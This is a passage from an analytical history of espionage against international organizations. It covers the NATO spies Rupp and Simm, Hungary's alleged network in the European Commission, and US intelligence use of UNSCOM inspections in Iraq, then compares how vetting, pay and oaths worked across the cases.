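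Rupp spied for about twelve years without NATO catching him, and stopped only when East Germany collapsed in 1989. Western investigators then learned that the Stasi had a source called Topas at NATO headquarters, but they did not identify him until 1993. The Los Angeles Times' *Germany Arrests Top NATO Official, British Wife in Spy Case* reports that the clues came from his controllers' files, which had passed into Western hands. German police arrested Rupp and his wife during a visit to Germany. The Los Angeles Times' *Spy Gets 12-Year Term in Germany* (1994) reports that Rupp admitted the spying at his trial and was sentenced to 12 years for treason, and that prosecutors called it the worst espionage case in NATO's history.

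Rupp's politics had been no secret. He told The Berliner that people put his left-wing past down to "youthful enthusiasm" and that a member of the FDP, a liberal party, had even tried to recruit him as a candidate. The people who discounted his past were being fairly reasonable, because a great many West German students held such views in the late 1960s, and NATO would have lost far more good staff than spies by refusing them all. Rupp differed from the others in having a secret agreement with the Stasi, and the record of it was in East Berlin.

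### Herman Simm

Herman Simm, who ran Estonia's clearance system and was responsible for protecting NATO's secrets there, had been working for Russia for about nine years when the country joined the alliance in 2004. He had been a policeman under Soviet rule and briefly led the national police after independence, before moving to the defence ministry in 1995. That year a former officer of the KGB, the Soviet security service, recruited him for Russian intelligence while he was on holiday in Tunisia. From 2001 to 2006 he headed the ministry's security department, which acted as Estonia's national security authority, and then stayed on as an adviser.

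Like Rupp, Simm could pass on the NATO papers he had access to. His department oversaw those that came to Tallinn, and many contained other members' secrets. Unlike Rupp, he also had a say in who received security clearances. The other 25 members had agreed to accept his office's decisions on Estonians, so he could have approved a Russian agent for a job at NATO headquarters, and a British or Danish colleague would have had no reason to object. No such case has become public, but the allies could not rule it out by checking Simm's paperwork, because it would have looked the same whether or not he had approved an agent.

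Vetting files are also valuable to a recruiter, because they record debts, affairs, drinking and relatives abroad. The head of a national security authority also knows who holds the sensitive posts, and he is one of the first people an ally would tell about a suspected leak. NATO's inspectors could visit Estonia to check that it stored documents properly. Simm's department would have received them, and a spy in his position had good reason to keep the safes and registers in order.

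The need-to-know rule limited the damage, because he could not easily obtain papers that never reached Estonia. But any member's authority handles enough shared material that a corrupt one can hurt all the other members, and under mutual recognition they have no routine way of detecting the corruption.

By most accounts, investigators found Simm through his Russian handler, who posed as a Portuguese businessman and was careless in approaching other people. Estonia arrested Simm in September 2008. The following February a court sentenced him to twelve and a half years for treason and ordered him to pay about €1.3 million in damages. Estonia deserves credit for prosecuting him openly, since it was a new NATO member and the case was deeply embarrassing. It had reason to, because he had betrayed Estonia as well as NATO.

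### Hungarian officers in Brussels

Hungary, an EU member state, spied on the European Commission. Panyi (2025) describes the spying in *Inside the Fall of Viktor Orbán’s Secret Brussels Spy Network*, after investigating it with Belgian and German journalists. He covers 2012 to 2018, when Viktor Orbán's government was in dispute with the Commission over media freedom, the courts and the misuse of EU money. The prime minister's office wanted early warning of the Commission's next steps.

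The Information Office, Hungary's foreign intelligence service, had about half a dozen officers working as diplomats at the Permanent Representation, Hungary's embassy to the EU. One insider told Panyi that the service used state databases, among other sources, to profile every Hungarian at the Commission who might be useful, and then chose whom to approach. It did not target foreigners. The officers offered money or help with a career, or appealed to patriotism.

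An officer whom Panyi calls V. met one Commission official several times between 2015 and 2017, usually in parks. Eventually V. asked him to sign a paper that would have made him a "secret collaborator". V. knew that a personal payment would not tempt the official, so he offered to find funding for an organization the man cared about, but the official refused.

Early in 2014, another official accepted an invitation to consult the foreign ministry in Budapest. Shortly before the meeting, someone moved it from the ministry to a café in a shopping mall. Only one person turned up, with a business card that gave no job title, and asked for internal Commission documents, saying, "We're both Hungarians, working for the same goal". The official refused and left.

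Some officers wanted to change the Commission's work as well as learn about it. Hungarian staff who dealt with economic questions complained that officers told them what to take out of draft reports. A security clearance offers no protection against this kind of steering, and it would not have offered much against the leaks either. The service wanted drafts and gossip about who was writing them. Such material is usually confidential but not formally classified, so staff can handle it without a clearance.

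Panyi could not establish how many people the service recruited, but there were evidently some, because one source said that existing collaborators suffered when the network collapsed. Budapest often demanded answers within a day, and officers began sending unencrypted messages. V. approached people so openly that some reported him, and his exposure in 2017 compromised nearly everyone else.

Gerhard Conrad, who ran the EU's intelligence analysis centre at the time, told the journalists that a diplomat may lawfully gather information through conversation, but breaks the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations if he pays for it or asks someone to sign a recruitment paper. By that test, the officers' conversations in parks were lawful, but asking an official to sign the paper was not. The officers had diplomatic immunity in either case, but an official who signed would have risked his career.

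### The officer who became a national expert

In 2013 and 2014, an officer called E. asked Hungarian staff for introductions to their colleagues. Soon afterwards, according to Panyi, the Information Office placed E. as a seconded national expert in a counterintelligence unit in one of the EU's security departments.

Despite their title, these experts are closer to the UN's loaned experts than to its seconded officials. Under the Commission's 2008 rules, they stay in the service of their employer, which continues to pay their salary. The Commission normally adds a daily allowance. A secondment initially lasts up to two years and can be extended to four, or exceptionally six. The experts have much the same duties of independence and confidentiality as loaned experts at the UN. They assist the Commission's officials and cannot normally commit the Commission to anything on their own. If they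 break the rules, the Commission can end their secondment.

Seconded experts, such as customs officers and epidemiologists, bring the Commission recent experience largely at their governments' expense, and they return home understanding how the EU institutions work. The risk of divided loyalty is modest in most posts. It is harder to justify in a counterintelligence unit, because the unit's job includes watching the governments that pay its experts.

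The official who had walked out of the café came across E.'s name in an internal directory. He and a colleague wrote to the Commission's security department. Someone there thanked them but said the matter was not serious, because E. had not worked on anything relevant to Hungary and would be leaving in a few days. One of the two officials believed that E. could see everything in the internal security system, including the personnel database, though this may be exaggerated. Even so, the department's answer was poor. A list of Hungarian staff would have been very relevant to the Information Office, and E. would still have known anything read before leaving.

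### The denials and the inquiry

Much of Panyi's evidence comes from people he does not name. He and his partners spoke to more than a dozen insiders, including staff the officers had approached, and one official showed him the business card without a title. Neither the Information Office nor the Hungarian ministries he wrote to replied.

The denials came mainly from Olivér Várhelyi, who led the Permanent Representation from 2015 to 2019 and then became a European Commissioner. Panyi judges that Várhelyi, given his position, almost certainly knew of the spying there. When Commission President Ursula von der Leyen asked him, Várhelyi said he had not known of attempts to recruit Commission staff, according to CE Report's *European Commission addresses alleged Hungarian spy activity*. He repeated this to members of the European Parliament in January 2026 and added that no intelligence service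 had ever approached him.

The Commission had set up an internal group in October 2025 to look into the reports. On 8 May 2026 its spokesman announced that it could not identify any serious security breach. He also said that the Commission could not fully establish who was responsible with the means it had. The headline of 444's *Az Európai Bizottság belső vizsgálata tisztázta Várhelyi Olivért a brüsszeli kémügyben* (2026) goes further than the spokesman did, saying that the inquiry cleared Várhelyi.

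Antena 3's *Rețeaua de spionaj a lui Viktor Orban a supravegheat ani la rând* summarizes a more informative Commission document, dated April and leaked that summer. According to the document, Hungary sent several intelligence officers to the Permanent Representation between 2013 and 2016. They asked Hungarian staff of the Commission for details of its work, discreetly at first and much more openly from 2015. As far as the Commission knew, this stopped in 2016, a year before Panyi's sources say V. was exposed. The document held only the officers responsible.

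The Commission confirmed the central claim of the press reports, and its confirmation is credible because it did not want to find spies among its members' diplomats. But it may have spoken to some of the same officials as the journalists, so the two accounts are not fully independent. Its finding about security breaches is much weaker, because it could not search Hungarian files or compel Hungarian officers to talk, and a recruit who had leaked successfully was unlikely to volunteer that. Piotr Serafin, the commissioner for anti-fraud work, who was responsible for the inquiry, is also a fellow commissioner of Várhelyi.

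The Commission also announced its result at a bad time, after Orbán had lost the April election but just before his successor, Péter Magyar, took office. Magyar had worked in Brussels during the period in question, and Digi24's *Comisia Europeană a finalizat ancheta ce l-a vizat pe comisarul maghiar Varhelyi* reports that he accused Várhelyi of not telling "the whole truth". Daniel Freund, a German Green member of the European Parliament, said he would have waited a few days for the new government, which might have had more information. He was right, since the Hungarian government had the evidence that the Commission lacked.

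The leak brought new calls for Várhelyi to resign (Euronews' *Commissioner Várhelyi faces criticism after spy ring confirmation*, 2026), but the inquiry had no consequences for him. In September Freund conceded there was no direct proof that Orbán had ordered the operation, though he found it inconceivable that the embassy had acted alone (Politis' *Θρίλερ κατασκοπείας στις Βρυξέλλες*). Magyar's government has since reviewed the Hungarian services. The findings Magyar announced in November 2026 concerned the surveillance of journalists, civilians and opposition politicians. He expected a parliamentary committee to decide soon whether to declassify parts of the review (Fakti's *Magyar*).

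### What a clearance could have caught

Rupp was the spy whom national vetting had the best chance of catching. West Germany had every reason to look for East German agents, and he was betraying his home state as well as NATO. Closer questions about his student years might have turned up a contact he could not explain. Once he was in the job, he became harder to catch, because each year of good work made his youthful politics look less important, as it had for Fuchs.

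Estonia also had reason to want to find a spy like Simm, but he helped run the vetting system meant to do so. Another Estonian agency could vet the head of the authority, but in a small country its investigators may well know him. Allies with better sources in Moscow might have had more success, but under mutual recognition they had no regular occasion to investigate him. Most of Estonia's experienced security officials in the 1990s had started their careers under Soviet rule, so Simm's past did not stand out.

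Vetting could not have worked in the Hungarian case. If E. needed a clearance for the security post, Hungary had to vouch for E. while employing E. as a spy. The vetting system may even have helped the recruiters. A Commission source told Panyi that when an official needs access to classified files, the request goes to the official's home state. A hostile member state therefore learns which of its nationals handle the most sensitive work and receives a completed questionnaire about each of them.

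The Commission's Hungarian staff turned out to be its best protection. Several refused to help, some reported V., and two wrote to warn the security department about E., even though the officers could offer them careers in Hungary and some of the staff had families there. No security clearance had shown that they would act this way, and the Hungarian state, which issues the clearances, would probably have preferred them to help the officers.

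## UNSCOM, American intelligence and the reform that followed

The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) disarmed Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. American agencies used it to listen to Iraqi communications, partly with its chairman's approval and partly, it seems, without his knowledge. The United States mainly wanted to learn about Iraq rather than about UNSCOM, unlike Hungary's officers in Brussels, who wanted to know what the European Commission was doing.

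### Inspectors on loan

The Security Council created UNSCOM in April 1991 under Resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire. UNSCOM had to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and help the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dismantle the nuclear programme. Iraq had to declare everything it had, and economic sanctions would stay in place until it disarmed.

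Few people can recognize a germ-weapons plant disguised as a pesticide factory, and most of them work for governments. *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (Tucker, 1996), which draws on Tucker's service as an inspector, lists ten states that supplied most of UNSCOM's hundreds of experts. These experts often came from national defence laboratories and served for two weeks or more at a time. During a mission they had the immunities of international civil servants and could not take instructions from any government. Tucker thought that national interests still influenced many of them, if only unconsciously, but that most mixed teams soon identified strongly with the UN's goals.

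Scott Ritter, a former intelligence officer in the US Marines, led many of the most intrusive inspections. In an oral history interview for Yale University, Ritter (1998) said that UNSCOM listed the skills a team needed and asked who was best at each. These were usually Americans or Britons, so they got the important positions and other nationalities got the lesser ones. He defended this because some leaders chosen for their nationality had been disasters. But this practice also gave the most sensitive work to nationals of the two governments most hostile to Iraq.

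Ritter's pay shows how much UNSCOM depended on Washington. The UN employed him from 1991 to early 1994. When he returned in July 1995, the US Defense Department paid him, because the UN's new staffing rules prevented it from hiring him again. Washington had to renew the arrangement every six months. Ritter often fought with his own government, but it could have ended his UNSCOM career by letting his contract run out.

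Inspectors on loan from governments signed an agreement that what they learned belonged to UNSCOM and that they would not report home without the executive chairman's permission. The first chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, knew that a government weapons expert could hardly refuse to talk to his own ministry, so he approved such reporting when the government was open about it. Ritter called this naive, saying that every inspector sent by a government privately debriefed it anyway. He also said that Russian inspectors briefed their embassy in Baghdad, which passed the information to Iraqi leaders.

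Some of Ritter's evidence came from American and British security reports, and he plainly distrusted Russia and France. But he praised two Russian colleagues as professionals whom he did not suspect of leaking. A senior American official told The Washington Post that Americans on the teams worked only for UNSCOM, but confirmed that the government debriefed them afterwards (Gellman, 1999). These debriefings breached UNSCOM's agreement unless the chairman had approved them.

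### Why UNSCOM needed intelligence

Iraq's early declarations were false, and the right to inspect any site was of little use to inspectors who did not know where to go. Tucker writes that American analysts were puzzled by photographs of large saucer-shaped objects. In June 1991 a human source helped nuclear inspectors identify them as parts of calutrons, machines that use electromagnets to enrich uranium. Inspectors led by the American David Kay then photographed trucks carrying calutrons away from a military site.

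The United States lent UNSCOM a U-2 spy plane. UNSCOM chose what the plane photographed and kept the pictures. Inspectors could study American satellite images but had to return them. At first the Americans showed these images only to other Americans, until inspectors threatened to stop using Gateway, the briefing centre in Bahrain.

The United States, Britain, Canada and Australia had set up Gateway to brief inspection teams. Gateway also helped to debrief the teams afterwards, and the four governments analysed what the inspectors had seen and sent the results to UNSCOM. Analysts who knew what inspectors had found could suggest better places to look, but the four governments also learned about Iraqi military sites from the same reports.

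Ritter thought the American photo analysis was poor at finding weapons that Iraq kept moving. Israel's intelligence service was good at tracking hidden targets and had been sending information through Washington, but under American rules officials could pass it on only if they could confirm it from their own sources. Ekeus was nervous about working with Israel, Iraq's enemy, and Ritter remembered him saying, "If this gets out, we're dead." Ekeus nevertheless gave his approval, and in 1995 Ritter began taking U-2 film to Israel.

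In August 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected to Jordan and described how Iraq hid its weapons programmes. The forces that hid these programmes also guarded Saddam, and they used the same coded radio channels for both jobs. Anyone who listened for hidden weapons would therefore also learn about Saddam's protection. Ekeus later said he had warned Security Council members about this in early 1997.

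### The scanners

The Washington Post described the eavesdropping in a report of 8 January 1999, which Klevnas reposted to a mailing list in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*. Ritter proposed in 1995 that Israel provide commercial radio scanners, and Ekeus approved their use the following year. Inspectors carried the scanners and recorders around Iraq, and UNSCOM had the tapes delivered by hand to analysts in Israel, Britain and the United States.

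The tapes included warnings that inspectors were coming and orders to hide material. Analysts could not decode them quickly enough to help inspectors during inspections, but UNSCOM learned from them how Iraq organized the concealment.

The CIA was also involved. In the American television documentary *Spying on Saddam* (Frontline, 1999), Ritter describes working closely with a team of CIA paramilitary specialists who helped plan inspections. He says that Ekeus knew who they were but that the two men did not discuss it. According to the documentary, the CIA supplied the listening devices, though other reports credit Israel. UNSCOM had asked for the help in either case.

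In March 1998 the United States took over the operation and replaced the portable scanners with automatic monitors, which sent the signals they intercepted by satellite to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American eavesdropping service. *Time* reported that agents from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency had entered Baghdad as UNSCOM staff to install the devices, hidden in ordinary-looking objects. *A Most Unusual Collection Agency* (Vest and Madsen, 1999) notes that other publications gave different numbers of agents and devices. The US government confirmed that it had installed equipment to intercept Iraqi radio traffic, but the details are uncertain.

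People involved also disagree about why the Americans took over. American officials said Ekeus and his successor, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, had worried that Iraqis would harm inspectors caught carrying scanners. Time adds that British analysts were tired of listening to thousands of hours of tape, 99% of it useless. Ritter said Washington had pushed Britain and Israel out to gain sole control of the results. Both explanations could be true, since the danger to inspectors gave Washington a good reason for a takeover it may have wanted anyway.

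After the takeover, UNSCOM could no longer check the results properly. Israel had provided complete transcripts, but the NSA sent only partial ones, and Washington let only Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, see them. American officials said they passed on everything relevant to UNSCOM's work. UNSCOM officials became so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to inspect the raw material at the NSA's headquarters. The visit may have reassured them about the material they saw, but UNSCOM still had no control over what was selected.

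An Australian specialist sent to Baghdad in July 1998 also had doubts, according to Ritter. The man reportedly told Ritter that the equipment was collecting a huge volume of data, that nobody had told him whether it was useful, and that the operation went beyond what UNSCOM was supposed to do. The account is plausible, but Ritter had a grievance. Washington had cut off his access to the intercepts, citing his marriage to a Russian and an investigation into whether he had improperly given Israel classified information. Ritter replied that Butler had approved all his work with Israel and that the US government had known about it.

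### The antennas in the camera system

Neither chairman seems to have approved a separate American operation. UNSCOM had cameras at distant weapons sites, and inspectors originally had to drive out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad through a chain of radio relay stations, which American technicians built and maintained.

Gellman reported on 2 March 1999 that these technicians were intelligence operatives who had hidden antennas in the relay stations to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. Aircraft and satellites have trouble picking up microwave links, which send a narrow beam from one hilltop to the next, so a well-placed relay station was valuable. One official told Gellman that Washington had wanted its own access to avoid relying on a multinational body that might stop operating.

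According to Gellman's sources, the CIA told Duelfer about the antennas so that UNSCOM's headquarters staff would not interfere, but nobody told Ekeus or Butler. Duelfer did not return Gellman's calls. If the sources were right, he knew his own government was deceiving the chairman he worked for and did not tell him.

Ritter's account offers some support. He told Frontline that he took his suspicions about American activity to Duelfer, who advised him to stop investigating or risk trouble with the FBI. Ritter did not say in the programme what the activity was. But he had also told Vest and Madsen that no American spies could have worked under UNSCOM cover in Baghdad without his knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with the story about the antennas.

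Other Americans at UNSCOM do not seem to have been in on the secret operation. James Moore, a US Air Force colonel who was UNSCOM's director of operations, clashed repeatedly with the system's designer over how little the designer disclosed. Washington eventually recalled Moore.

| | Portable scanners, 1996–97 | Automatic monitors, from March 1998 | Hidden antennas, from 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran it? | UNSCOM, with foreign help | The United States | The United States |
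| Who at UNSCOM knew? | The chairman and Ritter's inspectors | Butler, Duelfer and Ritter, among others | Reportedly Duelfer, but neither chairman |
| Who received the results? | Analysts in three countries, and UNSCOM | The NSA, which gave UNSCOM extracts | American intelligence |
| What is the evidence? | Ritter's account and American confirmation | American confirmation, with details from unnamed officials | Unnamed officials and documents |

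Ekeus at first told Gellman that the story could not be true. He said Iraqi counterintelligence agents kept taking the relay stations apart and would have noticed anything that did not belong. The objection was reasonable, although a relay station is a good place to disguise an antenna. By the time Frontline broadcast its programme in April, Ekeus was calling the operation wrong and "a fatal lack of judgment". Butler said only that it would have been wrong if it had happened.

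American officials had earlier denied placing agents on UN teams, but when Gellman asked about the antennas, spokesmen declined to repeat any categorical denial. The government also asked the Post to withhold the names of three technicians, which it would have had little reason to do if they were ordinary engineers. Gellman's main claim is therefore probably true, though outsiders could not check his documents.

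His sources also told him that officials had thought discovery unlikely. But an Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed encrypted transmissions and guessed, nearly correctly, that the Americans were running an eavesdropping operation from the UN's offices. Britain, an ally that was helping UNSCOM, intercepted his message and asked the NSA for an explanation in May 1997, but did not get one.

### Disarmament, bombing and regime change

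The American government defended the eavesdropping as help that UNSCOM had requested, and UN resolutions called on member states to assist the inspectors. Iraq had chosen to have the same forces hide weapons and protect Saddam. "Are we supposed to put our fingers in our ears?" one American official asked Time. Officials said anything useful they also learned about Saddam was a bonus.

This defence works well for the portable scanners. Ekeus had approved them, UNSCOM needed to understand the concealment, and no scanner could have picked up only the conversations about weapons. The defence is weaker for the automatic monitors, which may have served UNSCOM too, but only Washington knew what it was keeping, so UNSCOM had to trust it. The defence fails for the hidden antennas. One inspector told Gellman that UNSCOM had no interest in the troop rotations of an Iraqi army corps, and Iraq had agreed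 to relay stations for cameras.

The most damaging charge was that UNSCOM had helped the United States choose bombing targets. In December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days. Ritter said the strikes hit specific buildings at a barracks in Tikrit where the commander and Saddam's bodyguards slept, and that only his inspection team could have supplied this information. Butler doubted this, because the Pentagon had many sources and would not have relied on one. Officials told Time that the NSA's devices had recorded information that could help identify targets, but that the contribution was modest.

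Butler's objection doesn't settle the matter, because an air force can use an inspector's report to confirm what satellites have already shown, even if it would not bomb on that report alone. The officials' statement to Time makes it hard to deny that the eavesdropping had some value for targeting, though Ritter may well have been wrong that his team was the only source.

There is much less evidence that the United States used UNSCOM to overthrow Saddam. The CIA supported a failed coup in June 1996, and Ritter claimed in his forthcoming book that nine CIA officers were in Iraq with an inspection team at the time and might have organized it. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* cited a newspaper's observation that he did not prove all his claims. A White House spokesman said that no intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM had been used for regime change. His statement did not cover intelligence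 gathered for other purposes, such as material from the hidden antennas.

Ritter's account is hard to assess. He knew a great deal firsthand, and later disclosures supported some of what he said. But he was angry with Washington and was defending himself against accusations of spying for Israel. His emphasis also changed. In the Yale interview in October 1998, he said he had resigned because the United States would not support aggressive inspections, and he called American help essential. But even then he acknowledged that UNSCOM had learned things unrelated to weapons and that he had shared them with several governments, with the chairman's permission.

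The Frontline interviewees disagreed about whether cooperation could have stayed within UNSCOM's mandate. Ritter insisted that his own work had. Kay called the relationship "a bargain with the devil", because intelligence agencies would eventually use their access for their own missions. His view fits the hidden antennas well but the scanners less well, since UNSCOM kept the scanners under its own direction for nearly two years.

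### The end of UNSCOM

Iraq stopped cooperating before the newspapers published the details, banning inspections on 5 August 1998 and ending monitoring on 31 October. In December Butler reported that Iraq was still refusing inspections it had promised to allow, and the United States and Britain attacked without the Security Council's authorization. The inspectors left on 16 December, according to *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the panels* (Amorim, 1999), and UNSCOM never returned.

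The first detailed press reports followed on 6 January. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* traces them to sources in the office of the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan. American officials suspected that Annan's staff wanted to get rid of Butler, who took a harder line on Iraq than Annan did. They may have been right about the motive, but the US government soon confirmed much of the story. Annan said in March that he had no direct knowledge of American spying.

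Butler announced in February that he would not seek another term. He was absent when the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim briefed the Security Council on a review of Iraq's disarmament. Inter Press Service reports that UN officials said Butler had not been "invited".

Kay and others blamed Ritter for UNSCOM's collapse, arguing that his revelations distracted from Iraq's obstruction. Moghadam, summarizing Ritter's remarks at a policy forum, quotes him as admitting that the information about the CIA helped Saddam. But Ritter argued that lying about American policy helped Saddam too. Iraq and its supporters on the Council already wanted UNSCOM gone, and the bombing had made its return unlikely. The spying then made it very hard for UNSCOM's defenders to argue that Iraq should let it back in.

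UNSCOM had accomplished a great deal by then. Amorim's panel credited it with accounting for 817 of the 819 longer-range missiles Iraq had imported, and with overseeing the destruction or disabling of more than 88,000 filled and unfilled chemical munitions. The panel concluded that UNSCOM and the IAEA had eliminated most of Iraq's banned programmes, but that important questions remained, especially about biological weapons.

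### UN employees and one-way intelligence

Springer reports in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that the panel also advised the UN to use its own employees as inspectors wherever possible and to inspect only for the purposes set out in Security Council resolutions. Disarmament Diplomacy quotes the panel's advice that the relationship with intelligence providers "should be one-way only". Fourteen of the twenty members, including Duelfer, came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, so the proposals did not come only from UNSCOM's opponents.

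On 17 December 1999 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1284, which replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Under the resolution, reproduced in the United Nations' *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq Adopting Resolution 1284 (1999)* (1999), UNMOVIC's staff were to be international civil servants subject to Article 100, recruited from as many countries as possible and given technical and cultural training. The vote was 11–0, with China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining. China complained that UNSCOM had misled the Council.

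The resolution also strengthened supervision. UNSCOM had about twenty outside commissioners, but Ritter said that they met only twice a year and that Ekeus ignored their reports. UNMOVIC's commissioners would meet regularly and advise on important decisions, and the Council had to approve UNMOVIC's organizational plan. These changes gave the chairman more people to consult and made it harder to run the commission through a few trusted inspectors, though they would not necessarily have exposed a hidden antenna.

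Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat and former head of the IAEA, became UNMOVIC's chairman in 2000. Its inspectors worked under UN contracts, and the UN paid their salaries from Iraqi oil revenue. UNMOVIC trained recruits before they went to Iraq and kept a list of trained people it could call up. Blix welcomed intelligence from governments but said UNMOVIC would not give them inspection results in return.

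A UN contract removed the home state's control over an inspector's pay during the mission, but it did not prevent an inspector who planned to return to a government laboratory from talking to his old employer. The rule on intelligence at least meant that an inspector who briefed his government under Blix clearly broke the rules, whereas under Ekeus he might have had permission.

The reform probably deprived UNMOVIC of some expertise, though it is hard to say how much. Tucker thought people who had served on several inspections were especially valuable, because they knew the history of Iraq's programmes and noticed small discrepancies. An organization that recruits more widely and hires its own staff cannot simply ask Washington or London for the best specialist. But UNMOVIC inherited UNSCOM's archives, and the resolution allowed it to recruit from other arms control organizations, which reduced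 the loss.

When intelligence flows only one way, the government supplying it never learns whether its tip was accurate and cannot easily improve the next one. It may also save its best information for partners who offer something in exchange. Under UNSCOM, Israeli analysts had worked through photographs with inspectors and answered their questions, which was much more useful than sending a finished report. Blix accepted these disadvantages so that he could tell Iraq that his inspectors were not collecting for anyone else.

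### UNMOVIC in 2002 and 2003

UNMOVIC began inspections in Iraq on 27 November 2002 and withdrew on 18 March 2003, just before the American-led invasion. It carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites. It found some empty chemical warheads but no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. It also found that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missiles exceeded the permitted range, and it supervised the destruction of about 70 of them. Blix later said that inspectors had found something at only three of the sites suggested by foreign intelligence, and that none of it was a weapon of mass destruction.

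After the invasion, the United States sent its own team to search Iraq, led in its final phase by Duelfer. His 2004 report concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and found no evidence that it had kept a militarily significant one. UNMOVIC had therefore not missed a large arsenal, although its staff lacked American experts and governments received nothing in return for their intelligence. UNSCOM's aggressive inspectors had been much more confident than Blix that Iraq still had hidden weapons. Iraq had lied about its past programmes, but that did not mean it still had the weapons those programmes had produced.

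The record suggests that UNMOVIC could do competent work under the new rules, but the record covers less than four months. Iraq let inspectors into sites much more readily than before, in large part because it was facing invasion. Blix did not claim to have proved that Iraq was disarmed.

No scandal like UNSCOM's emerged over UNMOVIC's equipment. But the rule against sharing inspection results could not prevent a government from stealing them. In 2004 Blix said he suspected that the United States had bugged his office and home. If so, Washington was still collecting intelligence from the inspectors, though without the help of UN staff.

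### The IAEA and Iran

The IAEA, which worked beside both commissions in Iraq, has a permanent staff. Its statute forbids staff members to take instructions from outside the agency or to disclose confidential information they learn on the job. Under its standard inspection agreements, the agency needs a state's consent for each inspector it sends, and the state can later object to an inspector it had accepted. Iraq had no comparable veto over UNSCOM's inspectors.

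Ritter thought this openness made the IAEA careless. He complained that an Egyptian employee would tell his ambassador everything, and that Egypt would tell Iraq, so UNSCOM withheld information from the agency. But after working with its inspectors, he decided their security was better than he had expected and their technical inspections were among the best in Iraq. His experience is some evidence that an organization can use permanent international staff and still be effective, although he still considered UNSCOM better at dealing with concealment.

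A state's power to reject inspectors gives it some protection against foreign spies, but also lets it keep out people who know too much about its programme. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors. The agency objected that this seriously affected its work.

The dispute escalated in June 2025. Iranian media, citing documents that Iran said it had obtained from Israel, alleged that the IAEA had given Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists. On 12 June the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Israel attacked Iran the next day. Iranian officials accused the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, of preparing the ground for the attack with a biased report. In early July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA.

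Grossi replied that his inspectors had found no proof of a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon and that the decision to attack was political. This is a good answer to the complaint about his report, because an inspectorate has to report what it finds even if a government might use the findings to justify a war, but it does not address the separate allegation about the scientists' names. Iraq's complaints about UNSCOM show that such an allegation can be true even when it comes from a government with much to hide. But American officials confirmed much of the UNSCOM story, whereas Iran asked outsiders to trust documents that it had selected and published itself.

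## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The eight cases differ in how the spying affected the organization. Spying by one member state helped to end UNSCOM, while NATO lost years of defence papers to a non-member state and carried on much as before. The cases also differ in who chose the staff, who paid them and how the spying was discovered.

| Case | Kind of espionage | Who vetted? | Who paid? | What access made the leak possible? | How did it come to light? | What happened to the person and the organization? |
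|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| League of Nations: Italian and German staff | Member-state | Rome approved Italians from 1927 | The League | Ordinary Secretariat work | Some staff were openly fascist; historians describe the leaks | No known punishment; the UN Charter later bound states as well as staff |
| Los Alamos: Fuchs | Outside-state | Britain | Britain | Theoretical work on most parts of the bomb | Decrypted Soviet cables, then a confession | 14-year sentence; atomic talks between the allies stopped |
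| UN: American staff | Alleged spying for another member, the Soviet Union | The United States | The UN | None shown | Investigators proved no spying | Dismissals, some with compensation; American checks until 1986 |
| UN: Soviet staff | Member-state, mostly against the host state | The KGB and the Communist Party | The UN, but Moscow took the salaries | Residence and travel in the United States | FBI operations; a defector described the system | Exchange or expulsion; travel limits on UN staff |
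| Urenco: Khan | Outside-state, for his home state | Unclear: his employer or the Dutch security service | A Dutch subcontractor | Translating designs and visiting the plant | His employer had doubts in 1975; the partners learned in 1979 | Conviction overturned; the partnership survived |
| NATO: Rupp and Simm | Outside-state | West Germany; Estonia, where Simm ran the system | NATO; Estonia | Headquarters papers; control of NATO secrets in Tallinn | East German files; a careless Russian handler | Sentences of 12 and 12½ years; NATO kept national clearances |
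| European Commission: Hungarian staff | Member-state | Hungary, for posts needing a clearance | The Commission; the home employer for national experts | Drafts and knowledge of colleagues | Reports by staff, then journalists | No known punishment; the inquiry found no serious breach |
| UNSCOM: American operatives | Member-state, against the host state | The United States, if anyone | Mostly the United States | Relay stations and entry to Iraq | Journalists, using unnamed officials | No known punishment; the UN replaced UNSCOM |

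The evidence is much better for some cases than for others. Courts convicted Fuchs, Rupp and Simm, and the convictions stood. Much of what is known about Hungary's officers and the hidden antennas in Iraq comes from journalists' unnamed sources.

### Clearance by the home state

Home-state clearance does not seem to protect international organizations against espionage by their member states. In the cases of the League's Italians, the UN's Soviet staff, the Hungarian expert in the Commission's security unit and the American technicians in Iraq, the government that approved or supplied the person also received the information, so the approval did what that government wanted.

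The claim fits the American staff at the UN least well. The United States wanted to catch any of them who spied for the Soviet Union, another UN member, and its checks are not known to have missed a spy, though there may have been none to find. The claim is therefore too broad. It holds only where the state that issues the clearance also benefits from the spying.

Clearances did not necessarily work well against outsiders. Britain cleared Fuchs and West Germany cleared Rupp, although both governments had secrets of their own to lose. The eight cases give good reason to distrust a home state's clearance in one situation, but little evidence that it can be trusted in the others.

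### Pay, careers and oaths

The claim that pay and career prospects bind officials more strongly than oaths fits the Soviet staff best. They signed the UN's declaration of office but took both their orders and their income from the Soviet mission. Moscow also selected and watched them, however, so it is hard to say how much of their obedience was due to money.

The Hungarian officials who refused to help, despite officers' offers of money and careers, acted honourably but also in their own interest. Career staff at the Commission depended on it for their salaries, and signing a recruitment paper would have put their jobs at risk. Their refusal may therefore not be the counterexample it seems to be.

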